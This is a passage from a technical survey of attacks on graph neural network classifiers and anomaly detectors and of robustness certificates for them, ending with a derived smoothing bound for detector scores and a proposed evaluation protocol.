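These attacks suggest that GNNSafe and its relatives are vulnerable, but don't measure how vulnerable, because OddBall and the random-walk detectors use different scores from theirs and none of the three studies injects new nodes. Stadler and colleagues tested GPN while perturbing a growing share of a graph's features and edges. Their test shows how GPN performs as a graph degrades overall, but not how it performs under an attack that picks the few edges that add most to one outlier's evidence.

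Such an attack should be easy to build. GNNSafe's propagation is a weighted average of the initial scores, and the logits of a GNN have a gradient with respect to both features and edges. BinarizedAttack's rounding method could use that gradient to maximise the propagated score. The evaluator would set the threshold on the clean graph and report the share of missed outliers for each number of changed edges. The evaluator would also need to report results for nodes with few neighbours separately, because they are the easiest to hide.

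An attack on pixels with an unlimited budget should always succeed, but this check needs care on graphs because an attack on edges may fail even if the attacker can add as many as they like. If the detector in the six-edge example gave a weight of 0.7 to the node's own score, neighbours that score 9 could never raise the outlier above 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4. Where a node's own score depends only on its own features, this limit is a first step towards proving robustness to edge attacks.

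## What can be certified for graph classifiers

Existing certificates for GNNs guarantee that a classifier's predicted class stays the same, but they don't limit how far a detection score can move. For example, the logits (3, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7) give the same predicted class, so an attack could change the first set into the second without violating the certificate, even though this raises the energy score from 3.1 to 10.1.

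*Certified accuracy*, the usual measure of success, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It also excludes outliers, because they have no correct label. Still, a certificate for a graph detector has to cover the same changes to edges and features, so these methods are the natural place to start.

### Why graph defences need proofs

Defences tested only by experiment have a poor record on graphs. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, report that adaptive attacks soon broke them, and cite a 2022 study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

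Some graph models designed to resist attacks still lose much of their accuracy under a standard attack. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Nettack to change up to five edges for each of 30 target nodes in Cora-ML, a citation network. An ordinary GNN's accuracy on the targets fell from 98.9% to 15.3%. The accuracy of MedianGCN, which takes the median over a node's neighbours, fell from 100% to 24.0%, and AirGNN's fell from 97.8% to 56.0%.

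### Too many graphs to check

Classifying every graph the attacker could produce is infeasible even for a small network. Cora's 2,708 nodes form about 3.7 million pairs. Changing three of these pairs can produce about 8 × 10¹⁸ different graphs, which would take 260 years to classify at a billion graphs per second.

Deletions alone are much easier to check. Cora has 5,429 edges, so there are only about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ ways to delete three, which the same computer could check in 27 seconds. This is one reason many certificates cover only deletions. But such a certificate would not cover the attack in the previous section, which hid an outlier by adding six edges. Lai and colleagues note that most attacks on GNNs tend to add edges rather than delete them.

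Certificates avoid listing every graph in several ways. In the table, "message-passing" is the general name for GNNs of the kind described earlier.

| Method | What the attacker may change | Guarantee | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | Features, or deleted edges | Certain | Graph convolutional networks |
| Moment propagation | Features | Probabilistic | Message-passing GNNs |
| Exact search | Edges from a fixed list, in some tools also features | Certain | GNNs with ReLU units |
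| Sparsity-aware smoothing | Edges or single features | High probability | Any classifier |
| Message interception | All features of a few nodes | High probability | Message-passing GNNs |
| Voting over subgraphs | Edges, nodes and features, with one exception | Certain | Message-passing GNNs |

### Bounds computed layer by layer

Zügner and Günnemann developed certificates for graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a common type of GNN. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) lists a 2019 certificate for changed features and a 2020 certificate for deleted edges. For features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs in a paper, convex relaxation works as follows.

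1. Allow each feature to take any value between 0 and 1, while keeping the total change within the budget.
2. Compute the lowest and highest possible input, l and u, of every ReLU unit.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, replace the unit's bent curve with a triangle. For an input x, the output may be anything that is at least 0, at least x and at most u(x − l)/(u − l).
4. All the constraints are now linear, so a standard method can bound how far the logit of the predicted class stays above each of the others. If the bound is positive for every other class, the node has a certificate.

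The relaxed problem includes every real attack and many impossible ones, so the real worst case can't be worse than the computed one. With l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. If this slack makes the computed margin negative, the method can't determine whether an attack exists.

Edge changes are harder to certify because a GCN weights neighbours by how many neighbours each node has. In a simple average over a node and its three neighbours, each counts for a quarter, but deleting one edge raises the remaining shares to a third. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) handles this by bounding the changing weights with polynomials.

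Accounting for the attacker's budget can make the bounds much tighter. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from five neighbours, and the attacker may delete two edges. A method that ignores the budget must assume all five edges could be deleted, so its lower bound is 0. With only two deletions, at least three values remain, so the sum can't fall below 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) point out in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that the order of the calculation also matters, because interval bounds have the same subtraction problem when edges are uncertain. Suppose a neighbour with features (1, 1) may or may not be connected, and the next step subtracts the second feature from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 whether or not it is connected, but separate bounds on the two features give a range of −1 to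 1. Subtracting before adding up the neighbours gives the correct answer.

*Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, 2026) tracks probability distributions instead of ranges. It treats node features as uncertain, carries the moments of their distributions, such as the mean and variance, through the network, and uses the result to derive probabilistic certificates against feature changes of limited length. A weighted sum is easy to handle. If two independent inputs each have variance 0.01 and the weights are 2 and −1, the output variance is 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05. Activation functions require Taylor-type expansions, which are approximations, so a user should check whether the certificate allows for their error. These certificates don't cover changed edges.

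### Exact answers

An exact method can always determine whether an attack exists if it has enough time, but the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed GNN, as Lu and colleagues note. Their tool, Roblight, first marks every edge the attacker may change as unknown, then computes bounds that hold whether or not those edges are present. If the bounds don't settle the question, it picks one unknown edge and solves two smaller problems, one with the edge and one without. It also tests an actual graph at each step, which often reveals a successful attack immediately.

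Lu and colleagues used Roblight on a four-layer GNN for Cora, allowing only deletions. A single deletion can change the predicted class of 580 of the 2,708 nodes. Roblight proved that 78% of the predictions withstand any one deletion, 65% any two and 54% any five. It reached the ten-minute limit per node on 17 nodes. The percentages include wrong predictions, so certified accuracy would be lower.

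In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) translate the problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Their tool, GNNev, starts with the GNN's last layer and adds earlier layers only if needed. It is slower than Roblight. On four-layer GNNs that sum over neighbours, it solved 75% of the Cora cases within five minutes each, whereas Roblight solved 99.9%. But GNNev also handles changes to features, and Liu and colleagues point out that solvers of this kind can produce a certificate of the result, which Roblight can't.

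One set of GNNev results overstates robustness. For a three-layer GNN on Cora, GNNev proved 94% of predictions stable under one deletion and 89% under two, but it checked the predicted class against only the next class in the list, although Cora has seven. The test was restricted this way to allow a comparison with an older tool. When Lu and colleagues ran both kinds of test with Roblight on Cora, 84% of cases passed the one-class test and 63% passed the full test, over four budgets from 1 to 10 deletions.

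Exact tools can cover added edges, but only from a list the user supplies, and the computation required grows quickly with the list's length. When Liu and colleagues tested edge additions on node classifiers, they allowed one randomly chosen missing edge per node, whereas an attacker on Cora could choose among about 2,700.

The tools can also find attacks. Liu and colleagues tested a fraud detector for Amazon reviewers on 1,000 accounts that it classified correctly. Changing only the length of the username, within a range of 1 to 10, could change the prediction for 29.1% of them.

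### Voting over random graphs

Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) adapted randomized smoothing to graphs. Their *sparsity-aware* method classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. To make each copy, it deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with probability p₊. The probabilities have to differ because real graphs have few edges. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges and about 3.9 million missing edges, so even a p₊ of 0.2% would add about as many false edges as there are real ones.

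The proof is simplest with deletion noise alone, for example p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0. Suppose the attacker deletes r edges.

1. In a share 0.8ʳ of the original graph's copies, the noise has already deleted those r edges. These copies have the same distribution as copies of the attacked graph.
2. Let p be the share of the original's copies that vote for the winning class. At worst, all the opposing votes, a share 1 − p, come from the copies in step 1.
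3. The opposing share after the attack is then at most (1 − p)/0.8ʳ. If this is below a half, the class can't change.

p must exceed 83.6% for five deletions and 99.4% for twenty. The method estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

If an attacker inserts r edges, only a share 0.8ʳ of the attacked graph's copies lose all of them, and the rest could all vote for another class. That share must exceed half, so deletion noise can certify at most three insertions (0.8³ = 0.512), even if the original vote is unanimous. Certifying more requires noise that also adds edges, so that copies of the original graph may contain the attacker's edges too.

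That noise can destroy the classifier's accuracy. For insertions, Lai and colleagues set p₋ to 0.6 and p₊ to 0.2, which leaves a copy of Cora-ML with about 3,200 real edges and 788,000 false ones. The table gives the certified accuracy for this noise and for deletion noise with p₋ = 0.8. SimAug and the filter are parts of AuditVotes, explained below.

| Cora-ML | No attack, deletion noise | 5 deletions | 20 deletions | No attack, insertion noise | 5 insertions | 20 insertions |
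|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 78.1% | 65.1% | 48.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| With SimAug | 79.3% | 70.4% | 61.4% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| With SimAug and filter | 81.1% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

With insertion noise, smoothing alone is right 14.0% of the time at every budget, which is about what random guessing would achieve on Cora-ML's seven classes. The classifier presumably gives every node the same class, which makes it perfectly robust but useless for classification.

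### Cleaning the noisy copies

AuditVotes repairs each noisy copy of the graph before the GNN classifies it. Its best method, SimAug, learns from the node features which pairs of nodes are likely to be connected, then removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones, in numbers that match the noise. On Cora-ML, the measured tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class is 0.848 in the original graph, 0.172 after the noise is added, and 0.924 after SimAug's repairs. The smoothing proof works for any classifier, so it still applies when SimAug is treated as part of the classifier.

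The filter discards votes in which the GNN has low confidence. Lai and colleagues' theorem for this filter doesn't hold as stated, because it puts shares of the remaining votes into a formula that requires shares of all copies. For example, with p₋ = 0.8 again, suppose the GNN is confident in class A whenever a certain edge is present, which happens in 20% of the copies. Without that edge, it is confident in only 1% of all copies, always in class B. Class A then gets 20 of every 21 counted votes, and the theorem would certify it against ten deletions, but if an attacker deletes that edge, all the counted votes go to B.

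The certificates without the filter don't have this problem. The filter hardly matters for insertions, since SimAug alone reaches 71.2% at 20 insertions. At a budget of 20 deletions, the sound figure is 61.4%, not 66.7%.

### Intercepting messages

Some attackers control whole accounts and can rewrite everything in their profiles. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate against an attacker who may change all the features of a few nodes but no edges. It also takes a vote over random copies of the graph, made by deleting each edge with probability p_d and masking all the features of each node with probability p_a.

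The attacker's features can affect the target only if they travel along a path of edges that is no longer than the number of GNN layers. A path q with |q| edges survives with probability (1 − p_d)^|q|. For an attacker's node w other than the target, the probability Δ_w that anything gets through is at most

$$\Delta_w\le(1-p_a)\Big[1-\prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big]$$

where q runs over all such paths from w to the target. In the copies where nothing gets through, the prediction is the same as before the attack. The attacker can therefore change the vote share of any class by at most Δ_w. The target has a certificate if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ_w.

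In one test on Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794. With a single path, the formula gives 0.69 × 0.206 ≈ 0.142 for a direct neighbour and 0.69² × 0.206 ≈ 0.098 for a node two edges away, so more distant attackers are easier to resist. For several attackers, the bound becomes one minus the product of (1 − Δ_w) over all of them. Six attackers, each two edges away, give a bound of 0.46, and a seventh raises it to 0.51. No vote can certify a prediction when the bound is above 0.5, because the lead can't exceed 100%.

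This ceiling applies no matter how good the GNN is. If the method only masks features, with p_a = 0.85, it can certify at most four nodes. However, the method needs few copies. Scholten and colleagues found that about 2,000 copies were enough for Cora-ML and took 17 seconds, while the sparsity-aware method used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence.

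The classifier in the Cora-ML test was 79% accurate without an attack, partly because it received the target node's own features through a separate route that bypasses the masking. The certificate therefore doesn't cover those features, which someone trying to disguise a node would usually control. It also requires the defender to know the true edges, because an inserted edge opens new paths.

### Voting over fixed subgraphs

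*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) presents a voting method that divides the graph in a fixed way instead of using random copies, and its guarantee has no probability of error.

1. A hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random but repeatable number, assigns each edge to one of T groups. Its only input is the identity of the two nodes that the edge joins.
2. The method builds T subgraphs. Each contains all the nodes and features, but only the edges of one group.
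3. The GNN classifies the target in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins.

If an attacker adds or deletes one edge, only the group containing that edge changes, because each edge is assigned to a group independently of the others. The GNN therefore classifies the other T − 1 subgraphs as before, so at most one vote changes. If the method instead cut a sorted list of edges into equal parts, a single deletion could move edges between many groups.

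Suppose 30 subgraphs give 22 votes to class A, 6 to B and 2 to others. Each changed edge can at worst move one vote from A to B, which reduces the lead of 16 by 2. After seven changes A still leads by 15 to 13. After eight there is a tie, which goes to the class with the lower number. In general, if c_a and c_b are the votes for the top two classes, the certificate covers

$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

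changes, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Under this division, an injected node with 100 edges could affect 100 subgraphs, which would exhaust most budgets. Li and Wang therefore offer a second version that splits each edge into two one-way edges and groups each by the node it leaves. All of an injected node's outgoing edges then fall into one group, so the node can change only one vote, even if it connects to the entire graph.

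One changed edge now affects two subgraphs, but still only one vote for any given target. Suppose the edge joins u and v, whose outgoing edges belong to different groups. In u's subgraph, the change affects only v, because v has no outgoing edges there to spread it. In v's subgraph, it affects only u for the same reason.

Li and Wang claim protection against arbitrary changes, including changes to features. Their proof relies on the fact that a node without outgoing edges can't affect *other* nodes. But if the attacker edits the target node's own features, the change enters all T subgraphs and could alter every vote. The theorem should exclude this case but doesn't. Like the bypass in message interception, this gap leaves open the easiest attack for someone who controls the node.

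PGNNCert, from Li, Pang and colleagues, extends the idea to attacks on the training data. It trains a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs, so one changed edge can affect only one classifier, or two in the node-based version when the task is to classify nodes, because both altered subgraphs then serve as training data. With the edge-based version, certified accuracy on PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, was 74.4% without an attack, 51.8% at five changed edges, 26.0% at ten and zero at fifteen. Li and colleagues also attacked a node-based PGNNCert model for Cora-ML beyond its certified limit of 25 changes. Its accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% at 40 changes, although its certified accuracy was already 58.8% at 25. As with images, the proof may underestimate the model's robustness, or a better attack may exist.

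### How much of the graph the classifier still uses

AGNNCert's main results are a certified accuracy of about 70% at 200 changes for nodes and about 60% at 10 changes for whole graphs. Certifying 200 changes requires a lead of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. The paper's stated defaults are 30 subgraphs for nodes and 300 for graphs, so the node result must come from a different setting.

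With so many subgraphs, the classifier hardly uses the graph. A node in Cora-ML has 5.7 neighbours on average. If the method divides the graph's edges among 400 subgraphs, a node with six neighbours has no edges in at least 394 of them, and there the GNN can classify it only by its own features. Even with 30 subgraphs, at least 24 of the 30 votes on such a node's class are based on its features alone.

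Edge changes don't affect a classifier that uses no edges, so its certified accuracy against any number of them equals its ordinary accuracy. Certified results for edges are hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the accuracy of such a classifier. The same caution applies to AuditVotes, because SimAug rebuilds the graph from node features. On PubMed, another citation network, AuditVotes has a certified accuracy of 80.0% both without an attack and at 20 insertions. The certified accuracy of a classifier that ignored the original edges would also stay the same.

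Scholten and colleagues describe a related problem. If the test nodes were in the graph during training, a network that uses only features can memorise the labels that a GNN assigned to those nodes, and so appear both accurate and perfectly robust. Scholten and colleagues avoid this by adding the test nodes only after training, as do Lai and colleagues.

Relying on features may be acceptable for classifying papers, since their words are a good guide to their topic. It is riskier for detection, because a model that ignores edges can't identify an outlier that is unusual only in its connections.

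## Building a certificate for a graph detector

Eight differently worded literature searches, up to December 2026, found no published certificate for the score of a graph OOD or anomaly detector. A simple certificate takes a few lines to derive from existing methods, but it is harder to build one that keeps the detector useful.

### The closest published results

Two papers use the word "certificate" for weaker results. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) scores nodes by comparing their features with those of their neighbours, and gives a condition under which legitimate nodes score higher on average than adversarial ones. A threshold on that score could still misclassify many nodes. *TopoGuard* (2026) scores sets of documents by how well connected their similarity graph is. Its "detection certificate" assumes a clear gap in connectedness between attack graphs and legitimate ones, and the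 paper leaves a fully rigorous analysis to future work.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* includes the first study of certificates for Dirichlet-based models, the family that includes GPN, but it doesn't cover graphs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) came closest to a graph-detector certificate in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They study conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of classes that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A class joins the set if its score reaches a threshold, so an attacker tries to move a score across that threshold, as with a detector. Their method, CAS, averages each score over randomly altered copies of the input and bounds how far an attacker can move the average. They certified a GNN on Cora-ML against changes to node features, but didn't test outliers or changes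 to edges.

Other researchers have either certified graph models for other tasks or hardened graph detectors without certifying them. Lai (2025), in *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, attacks graph anomaly detectors and also proves certificates, but the certificates cover node classifiers and recommender systems. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the grouping of nodes. The evidence for hardened graph detectors is experimental. *MirGuard* (2025), an intrusion detector, lost less than 10% of its AUROC under five kinds of graph manipulation. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial training slowed the fall in detection rates under attack, though no hardened detector caught everything.

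The gap isn't due to missing theory, because a detector with a fixed threshold is a classifier with two classes, "accept" and "flag". Any certificate that works for an arbitrary classifier therefore also works for the detector. Li and Wang use fake-account detection as their motivating example, but a classifier for that task learns from labelled fakes, which an OOD detector doesn't have.

### A bound on the average score

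Suppose a detector with fixed weights and a fixed threshold t gives each node a score between 0 and 1. Its smoothed version works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the graph, and in each copy delete every edge independently with probability p.
2. Run the whole detector on each copy and average the node's scores. Call the exact average a.
3. Flag the node if a is below t.

Now an attacker adds r edges. In a share q = pʳ of the attacked graph's copies, the noise deletes all r of them. Those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original graph, so their average score is a. In the other copies, the score can't exceed 1. The new average a′ therefore satisfies

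$$a'\le qa+(1-q)$$

If the attacker removes r edges instead, the argument runs the other way. A share q of the *original* graph's copies already lack those edges, and these copies have the same distribution as copies of the attacked graph. They contribute qa′ to the original average, and the other copies contribute at least 0, so qa′ ≤ a and

$$a'\le \frac{a}{q}$$

The table shows both limits for an outlier with a = 0.2, when p = 0.9 and t = 0.5.

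| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, edges added | 0.280 | 0.352 | 0.417 | 0.475 | 0.528 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| Highest average, edges removed | 0.222 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.339 | 0.465 | 0.516 |

The outlier has a certificate for up to four added edges or eight removed ones. If an attacker does both, the bound on the score is p^(r₊)·a/p^(r₋) + 1 − p^(r₊), where r₊ is the number of edges added and r₋ the number removed. The bound is 0.471 for three of each, which is still below the threshold, but rises above it to 0.544 for four of each. These numbers were derived here as an illustration and are not a published result. The reasoning is a special case of the sparsity-aware smoothing in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski et al., 2020), applied to a score instead of a vote.

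Even an outlier with an average of 0 can't have a certificate for more than six added edges here, because the upper bound on its average after seven is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, which is above 0.5. The same reasoning limits false alarms, since an in-distribution node with an average of 0.9 stays at or above 0.5 after any five additions or any 15 removals.

The limit for removals can be much tighter if the evaluator uses all the copies' scores instead of only their average. After a removal, the attacked graph's copies correspond to some share q of the original copies, so a′ can't exceed the average of the highest-scoring share q. For example, if half the copies score 0.1 and half score 0.3, no number of removals can raise the average above 0.3. Using all the scores doesn't tighten the limit for additions, since a copy with a new edge could have any score. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the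 distribution of scores in a similar way, and on Cora-ML this gave smaller prediction sets than a bound based on the average alone.

### Estimating the average

No one can run a detector on every possible copy, so the evaluator estimates a from n random ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded numbers, the exact average exceeds the estimate â by more than the following amount with probability at most η:

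$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

At η = 0.001, this allowance is 0.059 for 1,000 copies and 0.019 for 10,000. The certificate for four added edges requires a < 0.238, so an estimate of 0.2 suffices only with about 2,400 or more copies.

The deployed detector also estimates its average, on a graph that may be under attack, and its estimate could be too high. The certificate therefore needs a second allowance, added after the bound. With both allowances, 10,000 copies are enough to certify only three added edges, and certifying four takes about 15,300 copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues also correct for both estimates. They used 10,000 copies and, for the test score, an inequality that gives a smaller allowance when the copies' scores vary little. An evaluator who certifies 1,000 nodes at η = 0.001 should expect up to one wrong estimate among them. Dividing η by 1,000 keeps the chance of any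 wrong estimate among them to at most 0.001.

Li and Wang's fixed subgraphs would avoid sampling. Suppose there are ten subgraphs, each with about 10% of the edges, and the outlier scores 0.2 in every one. Changing an edge can raise at most one of these scores, and only as high as 1. The average is then at most 0.44 after three changes but could reach 0.52 after four, so the detector is certified against three changes of either kind.

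### Scores without an upper limit

The bound requires a maximum score. The energy score has no maximum, and NODESAFE's training penalty doesn't guarantee one. Without a maximum, a single copy with a surviving edge could score high enough to dominate the average.

A developer could pass the energy through a logistic function to keep it between 0 and 1, or record only whether each copy's score reaches the threshold and let a be the share of copies that do. If every copy of an outlier scores 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the certificate covers four added edges. With a threshold of 0.5, no copy would be accepted, so a would be 0 and the certificate would cover six. But an outlier whose copies score close to the threshold would get a weaker certificate under this rule, because a copy that barely reaches the threshold counts as fully accepted.

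Recent conformal methods also address this problem. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) accepts bounded and unbounded scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) works with noise designed for sparse binary data, the usual format for storing a graph's edges.

### What remains after deleting 90% of the edges

More deletion gives larger certificates but leaves the detector less of the graph. The table assumes that the outlier's average stays at 0.2 and the threshold at 0.5.

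| Deletion probability | Copies in which a node with six neighbours keeps none | Added edges certified | Removed edges certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 9 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 94% | 46 | 91 |

The average won't stay at 0.2. At p = 0.9, a given path of two edges survives in only 1% of copies, so the detector relies mostly on the node's own features. An outlier with ordinary features and unusual connections will look more and more normal as p rises, until the detector accepts it without any attack. Training the GNN on thinned graphs, as smoothing methods usually do, helps it handle missing edges but can't restore the information those edges carried.

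A detector that ignores edges is therefore the natural comparison. *EvA* (2025) makes this comparison for classifiers, using an attack that changes edges to destroy certificates. With a 5% budget, the attack pushed a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy on Cora-ML below the accuracy of a network that uses only features. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking its accuracy on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

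### Propagation

In GNNSafe and related detectors, the random deletions have to come before both the GNN and the score propagation. If a developer smooths only the GNN's scores and then propagates them over the full graph, the propagation uses every edge the attacker added, and the bound no longer holds.

Propagation can also tighten the bound, which assumes that one surviving edge may raise the score to 1. Suppose the final score gives weight α to the node's own score o, which depends only on the node's features, and the rest to its neighbours' average. Then no set of edges can raise the final score above αo + 1 − α, which is 0.6 when α = 0.5 and o = 0.2. Replacing 1 with 0.6 gives a′ ≤ 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), which certifies 13 added edges at p = 0.9 instead of four.

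If the neighbours' own scores also depend only on their features, one propagation step needs no smoothing at all. For a node with d neighbours whose scores add up to s, adding r edges gives at most

$$\alpha o+(1-\alpha)\frac{s+r}{d+r}$$

With α = 0.5 and every score at 0.2, the worst-case score stays below 0.5 for up to five added edges if the node has two neighbours, and for up to 29 if it has ten. The detector keeps all its edges, and the guarantee has no sampling error. GNNSafe doesn't qualify, because its GNN uses the edges before propagation starts. GPN computes each node's own evidence from features alone, but it doesn't qualify either, because it spreads pseudo-counts, which have no fixed upper limit, over many steps. A developer who wants a certificate could choose a design that meets the conditions from the start.

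### A threshold that an attacker can influence

An evaluator certifies outliers in a clean graph, but a deployed detector may receive a graph that someone has already changed. The developer can use the bound to set a threshold that allows for such changes. At p = 0.9, an outlier with a clean average below 0.5 stays below 0.656 × 0.5 + 0.344 = 0.672 after someone adds four edges. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.672, the detector still flags every such outlier, but it also wrongly flags in-distribution nodes that score between the two values.

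An attacker can target the threshold itself if the developer sets it using nodes in the same graph. Lowering the scores of those calibration nodes lowers the threshold, which lets outliers pass without any change to their own surroundings. With 100 calibration nodes, the threshold that accepts 95% of them is the sixth-lowest score. If the attacker may have altered two of the scores, the developer can use the eighth-lowest instead. At least six of the eight lowest scores are unaltered, so this threshold can't be below the one from clean data. The change adds about two false alarms per 100 nodes.

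Changing one edge of a graph may alter many calibration scores, so counting the changed edges doesn't show how many scores changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues compute a certified range for each calibration score, then find the worst threshold consistent with those ranges. Their method guards against a threshold so high that it excludes the correct class, but the same calculation can be reversed to guard against one that is too low. In their test on CIFAR-10 images, changing two calibration labels reduced the share of prediction sets containing the correct class from 89.7% to 85.9%, while their protected threshold kept it at 90.1%. For a graph detector, the simplest precaution is to set the threshold on a copy of the graph saved before attackers had access to it.

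### Features, fake accounts and many targets

None of these bounds covers changes to features. The owner of a fake account can edit its profile, and the only defence within this approach is to randomise features as well as edges. CAS did this on Cora-ML by turning each 0 into a 1 with probability 0.01 and each 1 into a 0 with probability 0.6. Protecting only the target's own features isn't enough. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) attacks detectors by altering the readings of sensors other than the target. The message-interception argument of Scholten and colleagues applies here, since a score between 0 and 1 can change only in copies where an altered node's message gets through. At p = 0.9, if three direct neighbours rewrite their features and have no other path to the outlier, the outlier's average score can rise by at most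 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Fake accounts are a problem because each can bring many edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) deletes whole nodes as well as edges, so a single deletion removes all of a fake account's connections. Its certificates are for classifiers, but the derivation above also works with q as the probability that all the injected nodes vanish, as long as the noise never deletes the node under test.

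Attackers may also want to hide many outliers together. If they add four edges to each of 100 outliers, the graph has 400 new edges, and a certificate for four edges anywhere in the graph covers none of the outliers. A *collective* certificate instead limits how many decisions the attacker can change with one set of added edges. In the detector with one propagation step and scores from features, only edges that touch a node affect its score. If each of 100 outliers withstands four added edges and the attacker can add 40 in total, at most 16 outliers can escape, because the 40 edges have 80 ends and getting one outlier accepted takes at least five. Separate certificates would guarantee nothing here, because the attacker could add all 40 edges to any one outlier.

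The counting is harder for deeper GNNs because one edge can influence many nodes. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses the fact that each change affects only nearby predictions. On Citeseer, this increased the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to injected nodes, but both papers certify classifiers rather than detectors.

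### Whether an outlier with new edges is still an outlier

A certificate is desirable only if the attack doesn't change the right decision. An X-ray is still an X-ray after a small change to its pixels, but a few new edges can replace most of a node's neighbourhood, so the right decision for that node may change.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often this matters for classification. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes from known probabilities, so they could calculate any node's most likely class before and after a change. They then connected test nodes to nodes of the other class. The table shows how many nodes had a different most likely class afterwards, depending on how clearly the features reveal the class.

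| Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 38.2% | 58.1% |
| 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

When edges carry much of the information, changing four of them is often enough to change the correct answer. If a classifier still keeps its old prediction, Gosch and colleagues call this *over-robustness*. It accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness with the least informative features in the table. On Cora-ML, half of the nodes with a single neighbour kept their predicted class after more than ten edge changes. Over-robustness is a plausible explanation, but it can't be confirmed because the true class probabilities for Cora-ML are unknown.

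The same calculation applies to detection if the two classes are in-distribution nodes and outliers. In these synthetic graphs, two nodes of the same class are 4.2 times as likely to share an edge as two nodes of different classes. Each new edge to a known in-distribution node therefore multiplies the odds that a node is in-distribution by about 4.2. If the odds are originally 100 to 1 that the node is an outlier, three new edges reduce them to 100 to 74, and a fourth makes the node more likely to be in-distribution. A detector certified against four added edges would have to ignore evidence that would be sound if the edges were genuine.

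Whether that is a fault depends on what makes the node an outlier. A fake account is still fake whoever it follows, so a detector should discount new connections that look like tampering. But if a node is an outlier only because of its connections, as in OddBall's tests, enough new edges can make it normal, and the detector should then accept it.

Certificates against false alarms raise the opposite concern. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a genuine account and uses it for malicious activity while trying to stay undetected. The account's new connections may be the main sign that something is wrong, and a guarantee that the detector keeps accepting the account despite them would protect the attacker. In their tests, adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, reduced the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering its accuracy.

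### An experiment to test a certificate's usefulness

A convincing test needs outliers that a detector finds more easily with edges than without them. One suitable dataset is a citation network with one class left out of the training data. Evaluators should also use a synthetic graph with known probabilities, so that they can calculate the correct decision after each attack.

1. Train the detector on thinned graphs and add the test nodes only afterwards, so that it can't memorise them. Set p and the threshold on separate clean nodes, using smoothed scores.
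2. Measure missed outliers and false alarms without an attack, for the smoothed detector, the original one and a detector that uses only features. Set all three to the same false-alarm rate.
3. Calculate the share of outliers that the smoothed detector provably flags after one, two, three and more added edges, after removals, and after both. Include the sampling allowances, and report nodes with few neighbours separately.
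4. Attack the smoothed score directly with the same budgets.
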